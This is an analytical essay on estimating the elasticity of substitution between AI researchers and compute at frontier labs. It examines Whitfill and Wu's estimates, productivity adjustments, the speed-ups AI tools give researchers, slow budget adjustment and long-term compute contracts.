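σ = [change in ln L] ÷ [change in ln(p/w)]

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that compute also became 30% cheaper relative to wages each year. A frontier experiment would then have become about 2.9 times as expensive relative to wages every year, and σ would be 0.66 if headcount doubled each year or 1.04 if it tripled. These figures are no more reliable than the one-third assumption behind them, but they show that the assumption does not by itself lead to a σ near zero.

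### The $30 million objection

Another reader of the early version objected that the figures for research compute were far too low. The method implied that OpenAI had used about 1.3 × 10²⁵ calculations for research in 2023 and 2024, which would have cost around $30 million. OpenAI reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone, more than 30 times that amount.

Much of the gap probably arises because "training" was used in two senses. The ratio of one to three came from OpenAI's accounts, in which "training" cost $3 billion. Epoch AI estimated that the final runs of released models cost only about $500 million, so most of the $3 billion must have paid for something else. But Whitfill and Wu applied the ratio to a database of individual models, which leaves out most of the other runs. The ratio is also uncertain. If OpenAI spread its research cost over two years, as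 Epoch AI assumed, the ratio for money spent in 2024 was two to three.

In reply, they argued that an error of this kind need not affect σ. Suppose that the true amount of experiment compute is q times their figure. Then:

ln(K/L) = constant − ln q + σ ln(w/r)

where K is still the figure they used. If q doesn't vary with the relative price, ln q only shifts the constant, and the slope is still σ. They agreed that the objection should make people less certain of the results anyway.

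This reply is correct, within limits, when compute is measured in calculations. It also allows for differences between labs, because each lab has its own constant. Those differences are probably large. If all the R&D compute that Denain and Wu could not attribute to final runs went to experiments, experiments cost 9.4 times as much as final runs at OpenAI, 7.1 times as much at Z.ai and 3.4 times as much at MiniMax. These ratios are upper limits, and they would be lower in calculations than in dollars because chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments. But even a true ratio of 9.4 would cause no bias if it stayed constant at that lab.

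A ratio that changed over time would bias the estimate of σ. The relative price of researchers rose over the decade, so anything else that rose or fell steadily over the same years is correlated with it. For example, if q rose tenfold while the relative price also rose tenfold, the estimate of σ would be too low by 1. If q fell tenfold, the estimate of 2.58 would be too high by 1, and the true figure would be 1.58. The larger standard errors don't account for this possibility, because the random errors added to each variable were independent. Estimates of R&D compute spending from public filings can't yet show whether q changed because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, they don't track spending over time.

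For frontier experiments, the reply fails even in principle. The number of frontier experiments is xK/T. If true experiment compute is q times a third of T, that number is xq/3, so q is proportional to the number of frontier experiments. Assuming that q doesn't vary with prices therefore means assuming that labs don't run more frontier experiments when these become cheaper, but the regression was supposed to estimate how labs respond to that price.

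### Which unit fits AI research

In the early version, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose frontier experiments if they had to, based on a test of the first specification. If only calculations mattered, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the coefficient on the relative price, but it fell from 2.58 to −0.10. They concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck in an intelligence explosion, though they didn't change their views by a huge amount. They noted that the test was not conclusive, because if both specifications are wrong, adding a variable can make the bias worse.

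The later paper is more neutral. It repeats the test but adds that the first specification has better data, and says it is not obvious which specification is correct.

The neutral position seems right, because the test is weaker than it looks. Experiment compute in this dataset is training compute divided by three. An error in a lab's training compute therefore appears on both sides of the second regression, which alone could change the coefficient on the relative price, even if calculations were the right unit. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive. One reason they give is that nobody knows whether the need for experiment compute increases with training compute. Readers who know the study only from later citations may not realise that its findings are inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for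 instance, cites it for the possibility that experiment compute is a strong complement to research labour, without mentioning the opposite estimate.

The truth could also lie between the two units. Suppose that a useful experiment needs compute in proportion to T^θ, where θ (theta) is a number between 0 and 1. At a θ of 0, the size of the frontier doesn't matter and calculations are the right unit. At a θ of 1, experiments have to grow as fast as final training runs. The price of an experiment rises relative to wages if:

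θ × change in ln T > change in ln(w/r)

In the example where the price of calculations halved and training runs grew eightfold, the two sides are equal at a θ of one third. Above that, a falling researcher share suggests complements. With training compute growing 4.1-fold a year and calculations becoming 30% cheaper relative to wages, the threshold falls to about a quarter. At that value, a tenfold increase in the size of final runs requires experiments only 1.8 times as large. So even a fairly weak link between model size and experiment size would reverse the reading from substitutes to complements.

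Near the tipping point, the relative price hardly changes, so spending shares say little about substitution in either direction.

### What small experiments can reveal

Whether θ is close to 0 or 1 depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. Gundlach and colleagues investigated a related question, why language models had become so much more efficient to train. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team took a small model of a modern design, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

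They then trained models of different sizes, all with fewer than 30 million parameters, to see whether the savings depended on scale. For most of the smaller improvements, the savings didn't. A researcher could have measured the benefit of those improvements in a small experiment, however large the leading models had become, so the number of calculations is a reasonable unit for this kind of research.

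The biggest improvement, replacing the older LSTM design with the transformer used in modern language models, reduced compute by a larger factor at harder performance targets. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend to the largest models of 2017 and got a factor of about 77. They estimate that the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data together account for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

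A lab can sometimes discover that an idea works better at scale by running it at several small sizes and extending the trend, without approaching the frontier. The evidence for the transformer's growing advantage, for example, came from tiny models. So although most of the gains came from ideas whose value depends on scale, that doesn't necessarily support counting frontier experiments. The value of θ depends on the smallest set of experiments that gives the right answer, and those experiments may be much smaller than the scale at which the idea becomes valuable.

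The rule for dividing compute shows why relying on this is risky. A 2020 study recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. Later researchers traced its mistake partly to the small size of its experiments. Following the rule did little harm within the range the study had tested, but the harm grew as models got larger.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found more direct evidence that small tests can mislead. It separated advances that depend on large amounts of compute from those that don't, and tried both kinds on a small model. The advances that didn't depend on compute helped at every scale. The compute-dependent ones either made no difference to the small model or made it slightly worse. A lab that judged ideas by a single small test would have rejected them, even though the most important advances tended to be compute-dependent.

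The right unit therefore probably varies between projects. A team that makes finished models run faster can often check its work with little compute, whereas a team that redesigns the model itself may need much larger runs. If so, a lab's θ depends on its mix of projects and could change as that mix shifts.

The mix of methods could change too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists several ways around a shortage of compute, including better extrapolation from small experiments and methods that rely less on compute. In the frontier model, better extrapolation means a higher x. Whitfill and Wu assumed that x was constant, but if it rose as fast as T, the price of a frontier experiment would fall along with the price of calculations, and the two specifications would agree.

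Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose studying directly how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. One way to estimate θ from this would be to test the same ideas at many training-run sizes, record the smallest size at which the best ideas can be told from the rest, and repeat this for larger and larger target models. Calculations would be the right unit if that smallest size stayed the same, and frontier experiments would be if it grew in proportion to the target.

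Ho and Whitfill point out that checking results at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. The leading labs may not need to run the study from scratch, though. They already test ideas in small runs before large ones, so they should be able to check their records for how often the small-run results held at large scale.

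## Separating price effects from changes in productivity

What a lab gets for its money can change even when prices don't. If a better algorithm halves the calculations needed to test an idea, compute has effectively become cheaper, even if chips cost the same to rent. If AI tools let a researcher do two days' work in one, her time has also become cheaper, even though her salary hasn't changed. Either change can shift a lab's spending, and an analyst who looks only at prices will misread the shift.

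### Prices per useful unit

The model needs two more terms to handle this. A_K is the amount of research work that one unit of compute does, and A_L is the amount that one unit of researcher time does, both relative to a starting year. The CES function becomes:

F = [γ(A_K × K)^ρ + (1 − γ)(A_L × L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If a chip-hour does twice as much work for the same rent, a useful unit of compute costs half as much. In general, a useful unit of compute costs r/A_K and a useful unit of researcher time costs w/A_L. The lab's problem is otherwise the same as before, so the share rule still holds with these prices in place of r and w. The effective relative price of researchers is:

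(w/A_L) ÷ (r/A_K) = (w/r) × (A_K/A_L)

The spending ratio stays as it was, because the lab pays the same bills whichever units an analyst prefers. The rule is now:

ln(wL/rK) = constant + (1 − σ)[ln(w/r) + ln(A_K/A_L)]

Payrolls and rental contracts record wages (w) and the rental price of compute (r), but not the productivity of compute (A_K) or of researchers (A_L). If A_K and A_L grow in the same proportion, they cancel, and leaving them out does no harm. Otherwise, the analyst has missed part of the change in the effective relative price.

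A gain in researchers' productivity affects the researcher share in the same way as a cut in their pay. If AI tools double A_L while pay and chip prices stay the same, the researcher share falls if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1, just as it did when compute doubled in price. So a falling researcher share once researchers use AI tools may mean that they have become more productive and the lab has spent the savings on compute for them to use, rather than that compute is replacing them.

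If researchers' productivity doubled and their pay doubled too, because rival labs would pay for the extra output, the same amount of work would cost as much as before and researchers' share of spending would not change. An analyst who saw pay double relative to the price of compute, with no change in the share, would conclude that σ is 1, whatever its true value.

Choosing whether to count calculations or frontier experiments also means making an assumption about productivity. The number of frontier experiments is xK/T, so counting them sets A_K equal to x/T. This assumes that each calculation contributes less to research as final training runs get bigger.

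### One budget, four answers

Suppose the lab's spending ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.50 while the price of compute halves and pay stays the same. The table gives the implied σ under four assumptions about productivity.

| Change in productivity | Effective relative price of researchers | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|
| None | doubles | 1.5 |
| A_K rises 2.8-fold | rises 5.7-fold | 1.2 |
| A_L doubles | unchanged | none fits |
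| A_L quadruples | halves | 0.5 |

The first row uses the simple rule from earlier. In the second, better algorithms double the work done by each calculation every eight months, or multiply it by 2.8 over a year. The effective price of compute has then fallen much more than its rental price. The lab shifted its spending only modestly in response to this larger price change, so the implied σ is closer to 1.

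In the third row, AI tools have lowered the effective price of researchers' time by exactly as much as the price of compute has fallen. With the effective relative price unchanged, no value of σ can explain the change in the share. The estimate of σ is also very sensitive to A_L near this point. It would be 7.6 if A_L had risen 1.9-fold and −5.9 if it had risen 2.1-fold. It stays negative, which is impossible for σ, until A_L has risen 2.8-fold.

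In the fourth row, researchers are now the input whose effective price fell, and the lab spent a smaller share on them, as we would expect if researchers and compute were complements. The budget is the same as in the first row, but it leads to the opposite conclusion.

To tell substitutes from complements, an analyst needs to know only whether the effective relative price rose or fell, not the exact values of A_K and A_L. In this example, the ordinary relative price doubled, so the effective relative price rose if the ratio A_L/A_K less than doubled.

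### Why a longer history doesn't help

Collecting more years of data can't solve this problem by itself. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that a time series of output, inputs and marginal products does not determine σ if changes in technology may favour one input over the other.

Rearranging the share rule shows why their result applies to a lab:

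change in ln(A_K/A_L) = [change in ln(wL/rK)] ÷ (1 − σ) − change in ln(w/r)

For any σ other than 1, this gives a change in productivity that fits the budget exactly. In the example, a σ of 0.5 fits if A_L rose 3.9-fold relative to A_K, and a σ of 2 fits if it rose 1.4-fold. Each extra year adds one spending ratio and one unknown, that year's A_K/A_L. Even a perfect measure of research output wouldn't be enough to determine σ, because it would add one fact a year, but explaining that fact would require knowing A_K and A_L separately, not just their ratio.

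Pooling several labs helps if they share the same technology but face different prices. Whitfill and Wu include a separate constant for each lab, but this doesn't remove productivity changes common to all the labs. A constant for each year would remove them, but it would also remove most of the fall in chip prices, which provides most of the information about σ. With only 27 observations, little information would remain.

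Oberfield and Raval, who summarise the 1978 result in a study of US manufacturing, say that identification instead requires input prices to move independently of the bias in technology. Whitfill and Wu used local wages to try to capture such movements. This works only if skilled wages near the labs were uncorrelated with A_K/A_L. A correlation is hard to rule out over a single decade, with four labs and steadily improving algorithms.

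### The same dispute about the whole economy

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about σ from a similar pattern in national accounts. Since about 1980, labour's share of income has fallen in most countries, while computers and other investment goods have become much cheaper. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) found that the labour share tended to fall more in countries where the price of investment goods fell more. They estimated a σ of about 1.25 between capital and labour, and attributed roughly half of the decline to cheaper investment goods.

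Oberfield and Raval compared factories in parts of the United States that had different wages at the same time, to see how businesses with access to similar technology respond to the price of labour. They then added up these responses, along with the movement of business between plants that use more capital and plants that use less. For manufacturing as a whole, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of about 0.7. At that value, cheaper capital should have raised labour's share, so they attributed the fall in that share mainly to changes in technology.

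The disagreement between a σ of 1.25 and one of 0.7 is larger than it looks. If labour's share falls from 65% to 60% and the share rule has to explain the whole fall, the effective price of labour relative to capital must have risen 2.3-fold with a σ of 1.25, but halved with a σ of 0.7.

The factory estimate seems more persuasive for manufacturing, because it doesn't require an assumption about how technology changed over the decades. But its method is hard to apply to AI labs. The researchers had records for many thousands of plants, whereas only a handful of companies train leading models, and they differ in much more than the wages they pay. The figure of 0.7 doesn't carry over to AI either. AI labs can run the same experiment at a smaller scale, and Forethought points out that a washing machine factory has no obvious equivalent.

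### Assuming a trend in algorithms

A much easier remedy is to assume a rate of productivity growth and subtract it. Readers of the early version of the four-lab study objected that better algorithms make experiments cheaper. Forethought also argues that if algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

Whitfill and Wu therefore assume that A_K doubles every eight months, a rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 for language models. This adjustment lowered Whitfill and Wu's estimate for calculations from 2.58 to 0.89.

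The fall below 1 seems to come from a mistake. With A_K in the model and A_L constant, the equation to estimate is:

ln(A_K × K/L) = constant + σ ln(A_K × w/r)

A_K appears on both sides because better algorithms lower the price of useful compute and increase how much of it the lab has. But the paper describes the change only as an adjustment to the price of compute, and the left side of the underlying equation is K/L, without A_K.

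The two published estimates, 0.89 and 2.58, are enough for a rough correction. If A_K and the ordinary relative price both followed steady trends, ordinary prices account for 0.89/2.58, or 0.35, of the rise in the effective relative price, and algorithms account for the other 0.65. Putting A_K on the left side as well adds 0.65 to the estimate of 0.89, which gives a σ of about 1.5.

This agrees with the second row of the table above, where growth in A_K brought σ closer to 1 but not below it. When trends are steady, such growth can never bring σ below 1. So if calculations are the right unit, the corrected estimate still suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes, though less strongly than the original 2.58 did. For the years from 2020 onwards, the same correction lowers the estimate from 1.49 to about 1.2, which is too close to 1 to show whether they are substitutes or complements.

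Whitfill and Wu note that, in theory, algorithmic progress doesn't change the number of frontier experiments a lab can run, because it increases effective compute for experiments and for training by the same proportion.

The corrected figure depends on the estimate that A_K doubles every eight months. If A_K doubled every sixteen months instead, σ would be about 1.8. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025), written by one of the study's coauthors, questions the method behind the eight-month estimate. The method compares the performance and compute of models released in different years, which can mislead if labs choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are.

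The trend also differs from A_K because it tracks the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, while A_K concerns the compute needed to learn something from an experiment. The scale-dependent improvements that Gundlach and colleagues identified would have saved much less compute in small experiments than in final training runs.

### Estimating productivity and σ together

A more ambitious remedy is to estimate the productivity trends at the same time as σ. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, challenged the common view that this is infeasible. They simulated data from economies with a known σ and tested which methods could recover it. Estimating the production function together with the equations for input prices worked better than estimating any single equation.

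It worked best with normalised production functions. Normalising means picking a base year and measuring output and both inputs relative to their values in that year. The weight γ then equals compute's share of spending in the base year and no longer depends on the analyst's choice of units. The earlier example, with one unit of each input and a γ of 0.59, was normalised this way.

These results don't contradict the 1978 proof, because the method assumes more than the proof does. The method requires A_K and A_L to follow smooth paths that a few numbers can describe, instead of letting them take any value in any year. That may be reasonable for a national economy over several decades, but it is much less reasonable for an AI lab whose tools can change within months. The method also needs a good measure of research output, which AI labs lack.

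Economists can sometimes infer productivity from the choices of individual firms instead. *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* (2018) developed an estimator that lets labour productivity differ between firms and change over time. It notes that a much larger literature had estimated σ while assuming that technology favours no input. The estimator needs detailed records from many firms, so measuring A_L directly is more promising for AI labs.

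### How much AI tools speed up researchers

Analysts could reasonably ignore the effect of AI tools on A_L until about 2023, but they no longer can. Estimates of the effect in 2026 range from less than twofold to about tenfold, partly because they measure different things.

Controlled trials should give the clearest evidence of productivity changes, but they have become difficult to run. In METR's trial of early 2025, AI made experienced programmers about 20% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) tried again with newer tools and found that many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Those who expected AI to help most were the least willing to take part, so the trial probably understates the gain. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part.

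Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own judgement. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These figures differ partly because people use AI for extra tasks that weren't worth doing before. A_L should reflect value, since a lab doesn't benefit from finishing unimportant work quickly. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. These estimates deserve some suspicion, given how wrong the programmers in the trial were. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

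Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started instead from Anthropic's reported eightfold increase in merged code. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI doesn't help with the rest, the simplest model gives a gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8-fold.

This estimate of the overall gain hardly depends on how well coding can replace a researcher's other work. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 when the elasticity of substitution between them is anywhere from 0.5 to 2. This elasticity is different from the one between compute and researchers. If the two kinds of work are complements, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so only an enormous speed-up could have produced eight times as much code, and that frees up a great deal of time for other work. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough.

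The quality of the code matters more. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more lines, perhaps 1.8 times as many, on tasks where they could use AI. Adjusting for this, and for AI helping less with the most important code, lowers the gain to about twofold. If AI also makes researchers 1.3 times as productive at everything else, the simple estimate rises to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, although some of his colleagues disagree.

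Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. These jumps make a smooth trend in A_L a poor assumption for recent years. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also found a large difference between two Anthropic models. It randomly assigned people to use either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, and nobody worked without AI, so it can't measure the total gain from AI.

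The highest estimates come from the pace of progress. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

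That figure measures progress rather than A_L, because progress also depends on compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses it to estimate how much more productive researchers have become. She reasons that if overall progress has doubled, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Researchers are only one of the two inputs to better algorithms, so their labour must have become four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times by now because ideas have got harder to find. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

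These figures can't be used to estimate σ, because they depend on an assumed value for it. Squaring a speed-up of two or three to get four or nine is correct only if σ is 1 and both inputs have equal weight. With equal weights and compute unchanged, doubling research effort requires a 3.3-fold rise in A_L if σ is 2, and a 4.6-fold rise if σ is 0.8. If σ is 0.5, no rise is large enough. Kwa's method avoids this circularity because it doesn't use the elasticity between compute and researchers.

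Even the lower estimates are large compared with the change in prices. Suppose again that compute gets 30% cheaper relative to wages each year, so that the ordinary relative price of researchers doubles in two years. The table shows how the effective relative price changes over those two years under different assumptions.

| | A_L unchanged | A_L up 2.5-fold | A_L up tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A_K unchanged | up 2.0-fold | down 18% | down 80% |
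| A_K doubles every eight months | up 16-fold | up 6.5-fold | up 1.6-fold |

A fall in the researcher share over the same period would point to complements in the two cases where the effective price went down and to substitutes in the other four. Kwa's central estimate is enough to reverse the simple reading if A_K is unchanged, but even a tenfold gain is not enough if algorithms progress rapidly. An analyst of recent budgets therefore needs a measure of A_K for experiments at least as much as a better measure of A_L, and must also account for the cost of running the AI tools, which labs may book as compute.

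## When lab budgets do not follow market prices

The share rule assumes that a lab adjusts its mix of researchers and compute until the last dollar spent on each brings the same progress. A reader of the early version of Whitfill and Wu's study doubted that Anthropic had done this. The reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. These guesses imply that 1% more researchers adds about 2.5 times as much output as 1% more compute. A cost-minimising lab would then spend 2.5 times as much on researchers as on compute, but the reader put Anthropic's actual ratio at around 0.28. If so, the last dollar Anthropic spent on researchers would have produced about nine times as much research as the last dollar on compute.

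The problem remains when σ is not 1, because the link between an input's share of spending and its effect on output holds for any σ, as Cunningham and colleagues show.

Whitfill replied that the best available figures were OpenAI's for 2024, which give a spending ratio of 0.7. Using that ratio with the same guesses about output would shrink the discrepancy from ninefold to 3.6-fold. But Whitfill accepted the general point and suggested two explanations. Growing quickly is expensive, so hiring another researcher may cost a lab more than her pay. And a lab that buys computing in bulk may get a discount, so the last chip may cost less than the average one. Both would lead a lab to hire fewer researchers and use more compute than it would at average prices.

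### Constant and changing gaps

A discrepancy of this kind doesn't necessarily spoil an estimate of σ. Let w\* and r\* be the shadow prices of researchers and compute, meaning what one more unit of each is worth to the lab. The gap between shadow prices and market prices is:

m = (w\*/r\*) ÷ (w/r)

The reader's figures imply an m of about 9. Since the lab acts on shadow prices, its mix of inputs follows:

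ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + σ ln m

If m is the same at both dates, the last term is just part of the constant, and it drops out when an analyst compares the two. If m changes, the analyst gets:

measured σ = true σ × [1 + (change in ln m) ÷ (change in ln(w/r))]

Suppose the true σ is 0.7 and the relative price of researchers doubles. If m stays at 9, the measured σ is 0.7, which is correct. If m falls from 9 to 4.5, the measured σ is zero, because the ratio of shadow prices hasn't changed and the lab has no reason to change its mix of compute and researchers. If m rises from 4.5 to 9, the measured σ is 1.4, which makes compute and researchers look like substitutes when they are complements.

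A constant gap does invalidate any conclusion drawn from the level of the share. At a spending ratio of 0.28, researchers take 22% of the budget, which would normally be read as meaning that 1% more researcher time raises research effort by 0.22%. If the reader's guesses are right, the correct figure is 0.71%.

Whitfill and Wu's separate constant for each lab removes a gap only if it stayed the same throughout the period. Whitfill agreed that a changing gap could bias the estimate, since the cost of growing quickly might have mattered only from 2021 to 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding fastest. Using local wages as an instrument may not help much either. A strong local job market raises skilled wages and also makes hiring harder, so m is probably correlated with the instrument.

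Cunningham and colleagues argue that a lab's spending shares are informative even if the lab doesn't minimise its costs, because they reflect what its managers believe about the value of each input. That seems right only if the managers can act on their beliefs. If they are convinced that researchers are a bargain but can't find any to hire, the budget won't reflect that belief.

Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct method, which is to survey managers on how much more progress their lab would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Repeating the survey every year would show whether m was changing. Under a CES function, the three answers also determine σ without any prices. The inputs are complements if doubling both multiplies output by more than the product of the multiples from doubling each alone, and substitutes if it multiplies output by less.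 With the reader's guesses, that product is 1.77. If a manager expected output to double when both inputs doubled, σ would be about 0.46. If the manager expected a 1.7-fold rise, σ would be about 2.25. Few managers could tell those two outcomes apart, so the survey would be better at tracking the gap than at measuring σ.

### Slow adjustment

A lab that doesn't react to prices at all looks like the taxi firm. If the price of compute halves and the lab from the earlier examples keeps the same researchers and chips for now, researchers' share of its spending rises from 41% to 58%, and the formula gives a σ of zero.

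That zero accurately measures short-run σ, which reflects how much a lab changes its mix before it has had time to hire, order chips or reorganise its research. Long-run σ reflects the change once it has done all this. Suppose the lab's long-run σ is 2, and each year it closes 30% of the remaining gap, in logarithms, between its current mix and the one it wants.

| Years since the price fell | Researcher share | Measured σ |
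|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 0 |
| 1 | 48% | 0.60 |
| 2 | 41% | 1.02 |
| 3 | 36% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 31% | 1.66 |
| 10 | 27% | 1.94 |

An analyst who checked the spending share after one year would conclude that researchers and compute were complements. After two years, the price change would seem to have had no effect on the share.

Economists have the same difficulty with capital and labour. *σ: The Long and Short of It* (Chirinko 2008) describes a "fundamental tension" between the short-run data that economists have and the long-run σ that they want. *The substitution elasticity, factor shares, and the low-frequency panel model* (Mallick and Chirinko 2017) filters out temporary movements in the data to isolate the long-run relationship. Standard methods, which leave those movements in, gave estimates 40% to 70% lower. The long-run estimate in the working-paper version was 0.40, so standard methods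 would have put σ between 0.12 and 0.24.

The bias is smaller when prices keep moving in one direction. If compute gets cheaper at a steady rate, the lab's mix soon trails the desired one by a roughly constant gap, which cancels out when measuring changes in the mix. In the example, ten years of steadily falling prices would give a measured σ of 1.55 if the lab started out fully adjusted, and 1.92 if measurement began in the fifth year of the decline. This is somewhat reassuring for the DeepMind figures, which cover a decade. The DeepSeek and Anthropic figures cover only two or three years, so they are much more vulnerable to the bias.

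Slow adjustment can also push the estimate of σ upwards if one input adjusts faster than the other. A lab that has just raised a lot of money may rent chips within weeks but need a year to find good researchers. Its compute per researcher then rises sharply for reasons unrelated to prices. If compute happens to be getting cheaper over the same period, the lab seems to be replacing researchers with chips because of the lower price.

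An analyst can look for slow adjustment by estimating σ over one, three and five years. If the estimate keeps growing as the period lengthens, the lab is still adjusting. Whitfill suggested a similar check, adding the previous year's headcount to the regression.

### Long compute contracts

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show how firmly past decisions can commit a lab to compute spending. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year of September 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the terms of the largest cloud deals, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the latest minimum payments.

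| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | 2033 | only after a serious breach that Google fails to remedy |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | 2036 | only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to remedy |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | 2033 | after such a breach, or in part if capacity never arrives |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

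Anthropic owes the first three minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. The SpaceXAI commitment is large but much less binding. Its first deal was worth nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), yet either side could end it with 90 days' notice. A contract's total value is therefore a poor guide to how much it slows a lab's adjustment.

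Leases can be hard to change because lenders rely on the payments. Epoch AI describes a deal in which investors lent $34.5 billion to finance Google-designed chips for Anthropic. A separate company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders.

Fixed payments cause a problem that slow adjustment doesn't. Suppose the lab in the example has a contract to pay $1 billion a year for a fixed number of chips. The market price of compute halves, and the lab changes nothing. Its accounts still show $700 million for researchers and $1 billion for compute, so the researcher share stays at 41% and the share formula gives a σ of 1. An analyst who counts chips instead sees no change in compute per researcher and gets a σ of zero, but neither number measures how well compute can replace researchers.

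The two methods are algebraically the same as long as spending equals market price times quantity. When they disagree, recorded spending is based on old prices. Valuing the chips at the current market price corrects this and gives σ = 0, which should be treated as a short-run value.

A contract might instead fix the amount the lab spends and let the price per chip vary. If the price halved, the lab would get twice as many chips for its $1 billion, and both methods would give a σ of 1. That result would reflect the contract's minimum payment, even if the lab would have preferred to spend less on chips and hire more people.

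Quantities are also harder to match to prices when labs commit to compute years before using it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic has signed up for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Its compute in 2030 will partly reflect the prices it expected in 2026, so an analyst should match quantities to prices at the time of signing.

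These contracts probably constrain research less than their size suggests. They cover all of Anthropic's compute, and the company's software assigns work to different chips across its suppliers, so it can move capacity between customers and experiments. The company also doesn't seem to have been stuck with more compute than it wanted in 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that it bought about half of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments.

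The minimums would matter more if demand slumped. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage with little or no notice, while much of Anthropic's own bill is fixed. If customers cut back, Anthropic would have idle chips it was already paying for, and running experiments on them would cost almost nothing extra. The shadow price of experiment compute would then be far below the contract price. The lab would run more experiments per researcher, and an analyst who saw no change in prices could not explain why.

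### Rationed compute

Compute is rationed when a lab would pay the listed price for more chips but can't get them. Researchers nearly always want more chips than they have, but this alone doesn't mean that compute is rationed. Even a lab that could rent any number of chips at the listed price would turn down some requests because of the cost.

The shadow price is then above the listed price, and the two can move differently. Suppose the listed price halves, but chips are so hard to get that the shadow price falls by only 20%. The lab responds to the smaller change, so the measured σ is about a third of the true one, and a true σ of 1.5 would be measured as 0.48.

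The error reverses when compute gets more expensive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, when supply was tight. If the shadow price rose by 60% over the same period, labs would have economised on compute more than the listed price alone would have led them to. The measured σ would be 1.8 times the true one, so a true σ of 0.7 would be measured as 1.25.

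Experiments can become more costly to a lab even without a shortage in the chip market, because a chip running an experiment can't serve customers. If demand for one of the lab's products suddenly jumps, the shadow price of experiment compute rises inside the lab while the rental price stays the same.

Anthropic's short-term purchases show that an extra unit of compute can cost more than the average unit. The filing states that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year deals, but doesn't give the difference. Suppose it costs twice as much, and the lab spends half its compute budget on each kind. If a unit under a multi-year deal costs $1, the average unit costs $1.33, but an extra unit bought short-term costs $2.

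Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. In the example, the average price would then fall by 25%, to $1, while the price of an extra unit would fall by half. An analyst who used the average price would miss most of the fall in the price of an extra unit and overestimate σ by a factor of 2.4. This premium on extra compute is the opposite of the bulk discount Whitfill had in mind, where the last chip is the cheapest. If labs used to get such discounts and now pay a premium for extra chips, m has changed.

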